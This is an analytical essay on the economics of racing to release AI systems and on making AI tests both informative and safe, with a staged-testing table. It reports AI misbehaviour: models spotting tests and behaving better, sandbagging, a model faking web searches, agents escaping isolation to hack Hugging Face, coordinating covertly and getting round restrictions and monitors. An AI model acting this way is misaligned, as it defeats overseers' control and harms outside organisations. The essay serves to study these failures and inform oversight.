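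*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. The first to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the other has a chance x of being first. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected loss c. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%. Each country can expect 60 if both go at the normal pace, and a country that accelerates alone can expect 76 − c.

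If c is below 16, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma: each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If c is above 16, or in general above (0.5 − x)(A − B), neither gains by accelerating alone, so mutual restraint is stable. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate compares 60 − c with 44 − c, so c doesn't affect its choice, just as in Tan's model. Fear of a shared catastrophe can therefore keep two countries from starting a race, but it doesn't give either a reason to leave one on its own.

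The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar conclusion from simpler assumptions. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint becomes stable once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma because each side would prefer to hold back if it could rely on the other to do the same. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), which presents another RAND model, also suggests that cumulative shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

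Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas in the present race each side already expects the other to accelerate. That makes trust and verification more important, but it does not show that a large shared risk never deters countries from accelerating. In a version of Abraham and colleagues' game with repeated decisions, a country can punish a rival that accelerates by accelerating too. Restraint is then easier to sustain while AGI seems distant, provided that progress at the normal pace brings large benefits in the meantime.

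The size of the prize is also disputed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner would necessarily gain a decisive advantage over the loser. If the loser in the numerical example received 30% of the prize, a player would race only if the prize were above 28.

### Liability and prize-sharing in a race

Tan proposes to change the race by making the leader deposit collateral in advance. An additional liability of 2D (twice the cost of global ruin, or 2,000 in the example) would raise the racing threshold to the socially best level of 233. Tan accepts that nobody could deposit that much, but argues that a smaller amount would still help.

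The required deposit may be much smaller than Tan's formula implies. The formula assumes that the leader loses the deposit only if the system proves unsafe. But Tan also proposes that anyone who deploys without an independent safety certificate should forfeit the deposit, even if no disaster follows. If the leader were certain to lose it, a deposit of only 200 would be enough in the example, because the chance of disaster is 10%. That is still 20 times the cost of deployment, and the regulator would need a reliable certificate and a good estimate of π.

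The other remedy is to share the prize. The share that brings the racing threshold up to the socially best level is

S = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D],

which is about 48% in the example. A "windfall clause", under which companies promise in advance to share extraordinary profits, could provide some of this. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* models when companies would agree to one and finds that they would often still want to join after learning how far ahead each of them was.

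Prize-sharing suits a race because it rewards patience, but it would make matters worse in an industry that already experiments too little. A player who will receive nearly half the prize anyway has little reason to bear the cost of going first. If the share were exactly half, nobody would deploy, however valuable and safe the system was. Tan argues that too much delay is better than too little when the danger is existential. That is reasonable if the delay only postpones the benefits, but the same rule would be a poor one for ordinary software.

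### More rivals, more optimists

The number of developers, as well as the size of the prize, affects how much risk they take. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more companies, each devotes a larger share to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. A plausible reason is that a company's own precautions protect it only if it wins, which happens less often when it has more rivals. Above a critical number, companies keep racing even though each expects that achieving AGI would do it more harm than good.

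These results complicate the case against subsidies. In the model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also reduces the risk of catastrophe when there are few companies, because they spend enough of the extra money on safety, but it raises the risk when there are many. A government that subsidized every developer would therefore need to know whether the number of companies was above or below the critical number. Restricting the money to safe tests would be less risky.

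In an article explaining their results (UChicago Harris, 2026), the economists say that if one company can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too. A cautious public project could have the same effect. A promise that a company can quietly drop would achieve little, because rivals wouldn't believe it.

A developer can release too early even if nobody is greedy or reckless. In 2016, Nick Bostrom and colleagues described a "unilateralist's curse", in which several well-meaning people judge separately whether to take an action that any one of them can take alone, so the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Suppose a release would be harmful and each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of mistakenly thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. Requiring three of them to agree would cut the chance of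 a release to under 1%.

A subsidy worsens the unilateralist's curse by making it more likely that at least one developer wrongly goes ahead. If it raised the chance of this mistake from 10% to 20% for each of five independent developers, the chance that at least one made it would rise from 41% to 67%. The developer most likely to accept the subsidy would be the one with the lowest estimate of the danger, and that estimate may be the most mistaken. Developers who train similar systems and read the same research probably make similar mistakes. That makes it less likely that at least one of the five wrongly goes ahead than if they were independent, but it also makes agreement among them less reassuring.

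Tan describes a related problem that can arise even when nobody misjudges the release itself. A developer that thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe, and its rival's only 85%, believes that deploying first prevents an expected loss of 50 (5% of 1,000). This exceeds the deployment cost of 10, so the developer would deploy first even if the prize were worthless. The more it fears a catastrophe, the more eager it is to go first. Two rivals can each believe their own system is safer, although at most one of them is right.

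Safety research can also make developers bolder, an effect that economists call risk compensation. Suppose a developer gains 1 for each unit of a system's capability, the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% times the square of that number of units, and a catastrophe would cost the developer 100. Its best choice is a system with 5 units of capability and a 2.5% risk. If researchers then find a way to halve the risk at every level of capability, the developer will build a system with 10 units, and the risk will double to 5%. The risk would fall instead if the gains from capability levelled off quickly enough.

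*Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an online model of trade-offs between safety and performance, notes that worrying risk compensation can happen without competition, but that competition often increases it. The competitors' hostility also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that if competitors are only moderately adversarial, or the lagging one is not very capable, the lagging one won't use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. The paper contrasts this with races between highly adversarial competitors.

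### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

The public record of 2025 and 2026 contains several signs that developers were hurrying to release new systems. It contains little sign that they were free-riding on one another's releases, which would mean finishing a system and then waiting for a rival to try something similar.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests of new models from months to days. Later that month, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later said that some testers had felt the model was slightly off, but it had released the update because other tests and early users' reactions were good. The hurried release did limited damage because the harm was mild and OpenAI could reverse the update.

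Choi and colleagues cite the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma's February 2026 resignation letter from Anthropic, which said that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Tan cites the departure of safety researchers from OpenAI and other laboratories in 2024. People who resign are not a representative sample of employees, and the passage from Sharma's letter mentions no particular release. But free-riding would create pressure to wait, and neither paper reports anyone leaving because of that pressure.

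The clearest example of restraint is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

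In Choi and colleagues' terms, OpenAI behaved like a firm that stays out of the market after a bad test result, rather than one waiting to learn from its rival. The decision is good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes act on bad news from its own tests. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if restraint meant a large loss, because the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A developer with no replacement nearly ready would have given up much more.

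Anthropic also sacrificed general sales of Mythos when it restricted the model in April, but a related model soon reached the public. Restraint by one company seems to last for weeks or months.

Companies say that restraint slows them down. OpenAI wrote in November that its stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases, and both it and Anthropic want rules that would also apply to their rivals. They may have a self-interested reason to want such rules, because in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model a shared limit lets every company spend more on safety without falling behind. A company that wants its rivals restrained also has a reason to emphasise what it loses by holding back alone. It is also hard to estimate how many customers a company loses through weeks of delay, so the size of the first-mover advantage can't be inferred from these statements.

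Tan predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race, because the prize for winning would be as large as before. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July partly tested this prediction. It had some effect, since OpenAI later paused some of its work and leaders of both companies called for a slower pace, but neither company stopped developing more capable systems.

This evidence is much weaker than what economists have for oil. Hodgson could estimate free-riding from 26 years of drilling records, but frontier developers have made far fewer major releases, and outsiders rarely hear about the ones they postponed. Still, going by most of the evidence, the leading developers probably release their most capable systems too early from society's point of view, since they gain by going first and would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

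Free-riding on others' releases is more plausible where going first brings little advantage. A hospital that tries an AI system for reading scans may spend a lot to learn whether it works, and other hospitals can then use what it learned without taking any of its patients. Subsidizing such a trial could make sense, as long as the hospital can stop using the system and compensate anyone the system harms.

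### Too many releases and too few tests

A developer can release too readily and also test too little. In the five-developer example, a first-mover advantage was enough to make a developer go ahead with a harmful release, but no developer would run the worthwhile isolated test without a subsidy. The first-mover advantage rewards only the release, because customers rarely switch to a company for running a test that helps all its rivals.

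Counting releases and safety tests together therefore gives a misleading answer about whether developers experiment too much. A government could correctly conclude that developers free-ride on information, then make matters worse by subsidising releases. It could also correctly conclude that developers race, then tax all experiments and make safety tests even scarcer. In the example, the release needs a tax or a limit, while the test needs a subsidy.

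Choi and colleagues' model gives every firm that waits a free test, so it cannot show a shortage of tests, but it can show what happens when firms keep the results to themselves. Suppose both systems are dangerous, each firm's test has a precision of 0.9, and the tests fail independently. Both firms wait, and each releases its system if its own test finds nothing. There is a 19% chance that at least one test misses the danger, and one miss is enough for a catastrophe. If the firms ran the same tests but shared the results, a catastrophe would require both tests to miss, which has a 1% chance.

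A company that sells a coding assistant has good commercial reasons to test whether the assistant deletes customers' files. It has less reason to test for a fault that no customer would notice, such as a tendency to behave well only under observation, and the results might force it to postpone a profitable release. Public money is more likely to produce additional evidence if it funds tests of this second kind. Because developers may take more risks when a test reassures them (risk compensation), a funder should also keep the limit on release in place after a good result, until someone other than the developer has judged how much the test could have missed.

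## Whether tests can be both informative and safe

A test usually reveals more about an AI system when its conditions are closer to those after release, but it can also do more harm. A model that only answers written questions about computer security cannot break into anything, and its answers show only what it knows. If it also has tools, several days and a connection to real computers, its testers will learn what it does with that knowledge, but it may break into those computers.

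Safer tests are less realistic, and a good result from one can mislead. The model may have detected that it was being tested, or the testers may have failed to bring out what it can do. Some harms appear only once a system is widely used, or only in more capable systems.

### Models that recognise a test

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a test exposes 90% of the dangerous models that do not recognise it. If no dangerous models recognise the test, a model that passes has about a 1.1% chance of being dangerous. If half of them recognise it and behave well, the chance is 5.8%. If nine in ten do, the chance is 9.2%, which is so close to the original 10% that the test is hardly worth running.

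In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one example from a test and one from real use, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test example as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

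Whether a model recognises a test matters only if recognition changes its behaviour. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the technical report released with the model, gives some evidence that it does. In about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model remarked that it might be in a test, and it generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When researchers suppressed the internal signs of that suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

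In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by withholding information that mattered to a task. Across 26 tests unlike those in its training, its rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness itself reduced covert action. They could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model getting better at spotting tests.

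Those models are now old, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that models more commonly distinguished tests from real use than before. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents went further and studied how a test would score them. They already had the answers, but kept working for days to satisfy a check that the company's version of the test did not include. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate, was surprised by how obsessively the agents thought about the scorer.

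A developer can make a test harder to recognise by building it from real use. In *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025), OpenAI researchers took past conversations with users, removed identifying details and had a newer model write the next reply. Models could barely tell these tests from real use. The method also revealed that GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. This was the model's most common kind of deception after release.

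Replaying conversations works less well when a model can act on the world, because the testers also have to simulate whatever it acts on. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment alongside fixed tests, monitoring and audits that search for bad behaviour, and discusses the limitations of each.

### Abilities that testers miss

Researchers use the term elicitation for getting a model to show the most it can do, which takes skill, time and computing power. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers' safety policies commonly promise tests that do not underestimate a model's full capabilities. It is harder to know when a test has revealed all of them.

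For *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network that an attacker needed 32 steps to take over, and limited how much text a model could process and write in each attempt. With a limit of 10 million tokens, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps on average. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved models' results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have underestimated what a better-funded criminal could do with the same model.

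A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. Another team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably, partly because they were good at imitating weaker models. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct example brought out its hidden abilities, but the same training sometimes improved models that had been doing their best, so improvement did not prove sandbagging.

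Researchers did the hiding in that experiment, so it does not show that models sandbag on their own. But it suggests that an evaluator needs permission to train a copy of the model, which is more access than a customer has.

### Harms that need scale or a stronger model

An AI safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that persuasion and manipulation are difficult to evaluate before deployment. Harm to vulnerable users is also difficult to evaluate in advance. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 560,000 people. A trial with 1,000 typical users would have had an even chance of including nobody with such signs. OpenAI's estimate does not show that ChatGPT made anybody ill. A developer can write test conversations for such users before release if it thinks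 to include them.

Large numbers of agents can also do things that a test of one agent would not reveal. In July, OpenAI's agents found ways to leave each other messages, divided up the work and adopted one another's goals, although they were supposed to work separately. Some agents refused to take part, so testing a few individually might even have been reassuring.

Other failures begin only when a model becomes capable enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which the company let some of its staff use. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a technical restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it and sometimes found one. The company's tests before internal use had not covered these failures. The restrictions had looked adequate partly because no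 earlier model had tried very hard to get past them.

The simulated company network is a more measurable example. Among the models the institute had tested by February 2026, the best single attempt completed 22 of the 32 steps. In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this does not show that the model could take over a defended one. But a regulator who relied on February's results would have underestimated the best model's abilities within two months. Advocates of stopping fear a similar jump to a system that could defeat humanity on the first critical try, and tests on weaker systems can't rule one out.

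### Tests that did predict behaviour

Tests have also had some successes. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain long, complicated cyberattacks. After the events of July, OpenAI (2026) concluded that the abilities seen in those tests carried over to real systems. Nobody had predicted which company the agents would attack or why, but the test results had given governments good reason to worry.

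OpenAI had more reassuring results with its long-running model. It paused staff access, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and improved the model's performance on them. The improvement carried over to real use. The company also replayed some of the earlier situations with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and staff judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards. However, several weeks is a short period, and the company was evaluating its own work.

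Small tests can sometimes forecast rare failures too. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each of a limited set of questions. They found that as a set grows, its riskiest questions tend to become riskier in a regular pattern. By extending that pattern, they could predict failures among up to a thousand times as many questions. The method relies on the public asking the same sorts of questions as the testers, so it would help predict a rare failure among many requests for bomb-making instructions, but not a failure from a use that nobody had imagined.

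### What small geoengineering experiments can settle

Climate scientists have had a similar argument about solar geoengineering, a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Robock, Bunzl, Kravitz and colleagues argued in *A Test for Geoengineering?* (2010) that nobody can test how the particles would affect the climate without releasing them at full scale.

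Their first reason was that a small release can show how droplets form, but not how they grow when new material enters an existing cloud of them, as it would in a real programme. Larger droplets reflect less sunlight for their weight and fall sooner, so their growth determines how much material the programme would need. Testing that growth would require an existing cloud, which would not stay in one place. Their second reason was that the climate varies so much naturally that scientists could detect the response only if the cooling were strong and lasted about a decade. Such a test would effectively be geoengineering, and it could disrupt food production for large numbers of people.

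Small experiments could still settle narrower questions. Dykema and colleagues (2014), in *Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment*, proposed releasing a small amount of material from a balloon and measuring how the particles behaved and how they affected the chemistry of the surrounding air. The measurements could correct the models used to predict damage to the ozone layer, though they would reveal nothing about rainfall in India. Harvard abandoned the project in 2024 before releasing anything, so even a small, informative test may not happen if the public objects to what it might lead to.

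AI developers have some advantages over researchers who experiment on the atmosphere. They can run the same model a thousand times from the same starting point and vary one condition at a time. But a model, unlike the atmosphere, may behave differently because someone is measuring it. For both technologies, a funder should ask which narrow question a small test would answer and treat the larger one as still open. For example, an isolated test can show whether a model is able to disable a monitor, but not how society will change when a billion people rely on the model.

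### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The tests were supposed to run in isolation, but agents got out. Over several days, they broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data, though no person had told them to. OpenAI said all the evidence suggested that they were trying to find answers to the test.

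OpenAI had run the test without the filters that stop its released models from pursuing dangerous hacking, because it wanted to know the most the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure in the same kind of test. The monitoring system in use by August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI obtained both results after the incident, when it knew what to look for, so they may overstate how well the safeguards work.

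Making a test more realistic can also make it safer. For example, a developer who wants to know how a model will behave after release should test it with its release safeguards on. Testing with the safeguards off shows what the model could do if a criminal got past them or stole the weights. This test is also necessary, but it needs much stronger isolation.

People also missed warnings. In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders handling a related security problem in early July did not realise what those signs meant, and the tests resumed after repairs.

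Three investigators sent by METR and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files to examine and relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. They don't think that agent deceived them, but Cotra told Axios they had no way to confirm this.

### Two pauses and what they cost

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. The company acknowledged that as models improve, developing and testing them internally becomes riskier.

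The attack was only one of the reasons for the pause. OpenAI also had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be capable enough at hacking to count as "Critical" under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The framework requires safeguards for such a model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety. The evidence about Astra therefore changed the developer's plans before release, as test results are supposed to.

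The stronger safeguards soon failed. On 20 September, a research model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot while working on a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

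OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and all tool use for its most capable models. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades the company had made after July had proved insufficient. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

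In October, OpenAI stopped giving frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). It also had its strongest models search for holes in the new isolation. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, they found, among other things, ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between supposedly separate tasks. It is much better for a friendly model to find such holes first. But an offline imitation of the internet is less realistic than the real internet and gives a model one more clue that it is being tested.

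OpenAI wrote in August that its security work had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research. Monitoring alone used computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used. If half the cost of the test in the five-developer example, or 1.5, is for running the model, monitoring adds 0.3 and raises the developer's shortfall from 1.4 to 1.7. A subsidy of 1.5 would then cover the shortfall only if the developer left out monitoring. A funder should therefore count safeguards as part of the test's cost and refuse to pay for a test without them.

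### Similar incidents elsewhere

Every major AI developer had reported recent cyber incidents by mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI can look uniquely careless because it has published more about its failures than most companies. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, records that one of Meta's models hacked an outside system after an independent testing company set up its environment incorrectly. That case weakens the argument for moving tests from developers to outside evaluators, because outsiders can be careless too.

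Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevented misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. But TechSpot reports that Anthropic has admitted its agents left a test environment and hacked three organisations. Openly published models have also escaped from isolated environments, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

None of these incidents came close to a shared catastrophe, but they show that tests already cause some harm to outsiders. A test can therefore have the same spillover that makes subsidised releases dangerous. More broadly, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building their systems, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices meant to manage those risks.

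### Assessing a test before paying for it

A funder should therefore require a risk assessment for the test itself. The chance that a test causes a catastrophe is roughly the chance that the system escapes multiplied by the chance that an escape becomes catastrophic. The grant described earlier capped this product at 0.01%. If the chance of an escape is 5%, the chance that an escape becomes catastrophic can be at most 0.2%. If better isolation cut the chance of an escape to 1%, the chance that an escape becomes catastrophic could be as high as 1%.

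The Next Web counted at least three escapes by OpenAI's evaluation agents within three weeks. Nobody has published the number of comparable tests, so the rate of escapes per test is unknown. But a funder should be sceptical if a developer claims a one in a thousand chance of any escape during a long series of tests on a highly capable model with its safeguards lowered.

The chance that an escape turns catastrophic depends on the model's capabilities and goals. In July, the agents were trying to get answers to a test. A stronger model with a different goal might do far more damage after the same escape, so one incident ending well doesn't mean the next will. Cotra told Axios that relying only on securing test environments was a "losing battle", because agents would be much more capable in six months. On this view, developers also have to change their models' goals.

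An assessment should also consider whether safeguards could fail together, an issue in the dispute over bird flu experiments. In September, OpenAI's alarm worked but its automatic shutdown did not, so the alarm was of limited use until a person intervened. A reviewer should ask to see the whole sequence work, from the first alert to the end of the run. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

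OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The company hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments used in other safety-critical industries. It concedes that matching the rigor of safety cases for aircraft or nuclear power will be hard. A funder could now require a safety case for each risky test, have someone other than the developer check it, and decline to pay if the argument is weak. A page would probably be enough for a test that consists only of giving a model written questions.

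### Learning when mistakes are final

There is also a theoretical reason to be careful about learning by trial. In what computer scientists call "online learning", a learner faces one situation after another and has to act in each. Many online learning algorithms guarantee that the learner's average result will approach that of a good strategy. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that these guarantees typically assume every mistake is recoverable. The algorithms more or less try everything and stop doing what goes badly.

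For example, a learner that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds has an error rate of only 1%. But if each mistake has a 5% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster in all 10,000 rounds is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

Plaut and colleagues therefore treat the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The learner tries to maximise the product of these chances, so many good rounds can't make up for one very bad one. It can ask a mentor what to do, but only a limited number of times. It can also apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones.

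Their first result is that, in general, an algorithm either keeps asking the mentor for help in a fixed share of rounds forever or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behavior is simple enough for an ordinary online learner to learn, their algorithm does almost as well as the mentor in the long run and asks for help less and less often. Roughly, it asks when an action would take it into a situation unlike those where the mentor has shown that action to be acceptable.

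The mentor's advice replaces the trials that would have been most dangerous. A developer could apply the idea by training its agents to ask a person before doing anything unfamiliar. OpenAI has started to do something similar. In its July test of 898 tasks, the agents' discussions were overwhelmingly about the 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The company now rewards models for recognising an impossible task and either asking for clarification or stopping.

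A mentor is useful only if it knows what is safe and has the authority to say so. During the July incident, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but did so after another agent sent it a go-ahead. It had, in a sense, asked the wrong mentor for help. A system more capable than anything before it may have no suitable mentor. The theorem shows only that the learner will do nearly as well as its mentor, so asking human experts doesn't guarantee safety if they don't know which actions are dangerous.

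### From the least to the most exposed test

Developers can reduce the conflict between learning from tests and keeping them safe by running safer tests first and using the results to decide whether to run riskier ones. OpenAI already divides a model's development into isolated research, internal use and external use. Its experience in 2026 suggests dividing these stages further.

| Step | Who or what could be harmed | Evidence that should permit it |
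|---|---|---|
| 1. Written questions, with no tools or network | Few people, unless someone steals the model or misuses its answers | Secure storage of the weights and a written estimate of the model's likely abilities |
| 2. Tools in an offline imitation of the world, with safeguards on | Outsiders, if the isolation fails | Failure of strong models and human experts to break the repaired isolation; a successful shutdown drill |
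| 3. The same, with safeguards lowered to find the model's limits | As in step 2, but with a model more likely to attempt an escape | No unexplained escape attempts in step 2; an outside check of the risk assessment |
| 4. Limited use by the developer's staff | The company's systems, and others connected to them | Good results on tests the model can't easily recognise; monitors that catch planted misbehaviour |
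| 5. Use by selected outsiders | Those users and the people their work affects | A period of internal use without serious unexplained failures; a working way to withdraw access |
| 6. Gradual general release on the developer's servers | The public | Few new kinds of failure in step 5; failure of outside experts to break the safeguards broadly |
| 7. Publication of the weights | Everyone, with no way to withdraw the model | Evidence from step 3 that the model is acceptably safe with every safeguard removed |

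Step 3 comes before staff use because the developer needs to know what a model could do before connecting it to company systems. But step 3 may be more dangerous than staff use, so a funder should not assume that every isolated test is safe. If step 1 already shows that a model would be extremely good at hacking, the developer may do better to skip step 3 and assume the worst.

The evidence for step 4 is the hardest to get, because that is where a model first does real work. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' controls, that strong tests suggest it has no tendency to do so, that it never tried to during internal use, and that monitors would detect any reasoning about subverting the controls. A developer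 can't make the third claim until internal use has begun, so it belongs with the evidence for step 5. The developer should be able to support the other three before step 4.

Planting misbehaviour makes it possible to estimate how often a monitor misses it. If a monitor catches all of 60 planted attempts, the rule of three puts its miss rate at no more than about 5%, with 95% confidence. This estimate applies only to attempts like the planted ones, so people who did not build the monitor should write them. Embedded evaluators could do this. GovAI recommends that these evaluators cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, those agents' permissions, and alignment.

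At step 5, the developer should choose users who can reveal problems and are unlikely to cause them, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. At step 6, it should cap the number of users and raise the cap as long as the results are good.

A developer should also be ready to move a model back to an earlier step, which it can't do after step 7. OpenAI moved its long-running model back when it paused staff access and returned to testing. A model should go back at least one step if it fails in a new way. It should also go back if its abilities increase greatly, because evidence about the weaker version may no longer apply.
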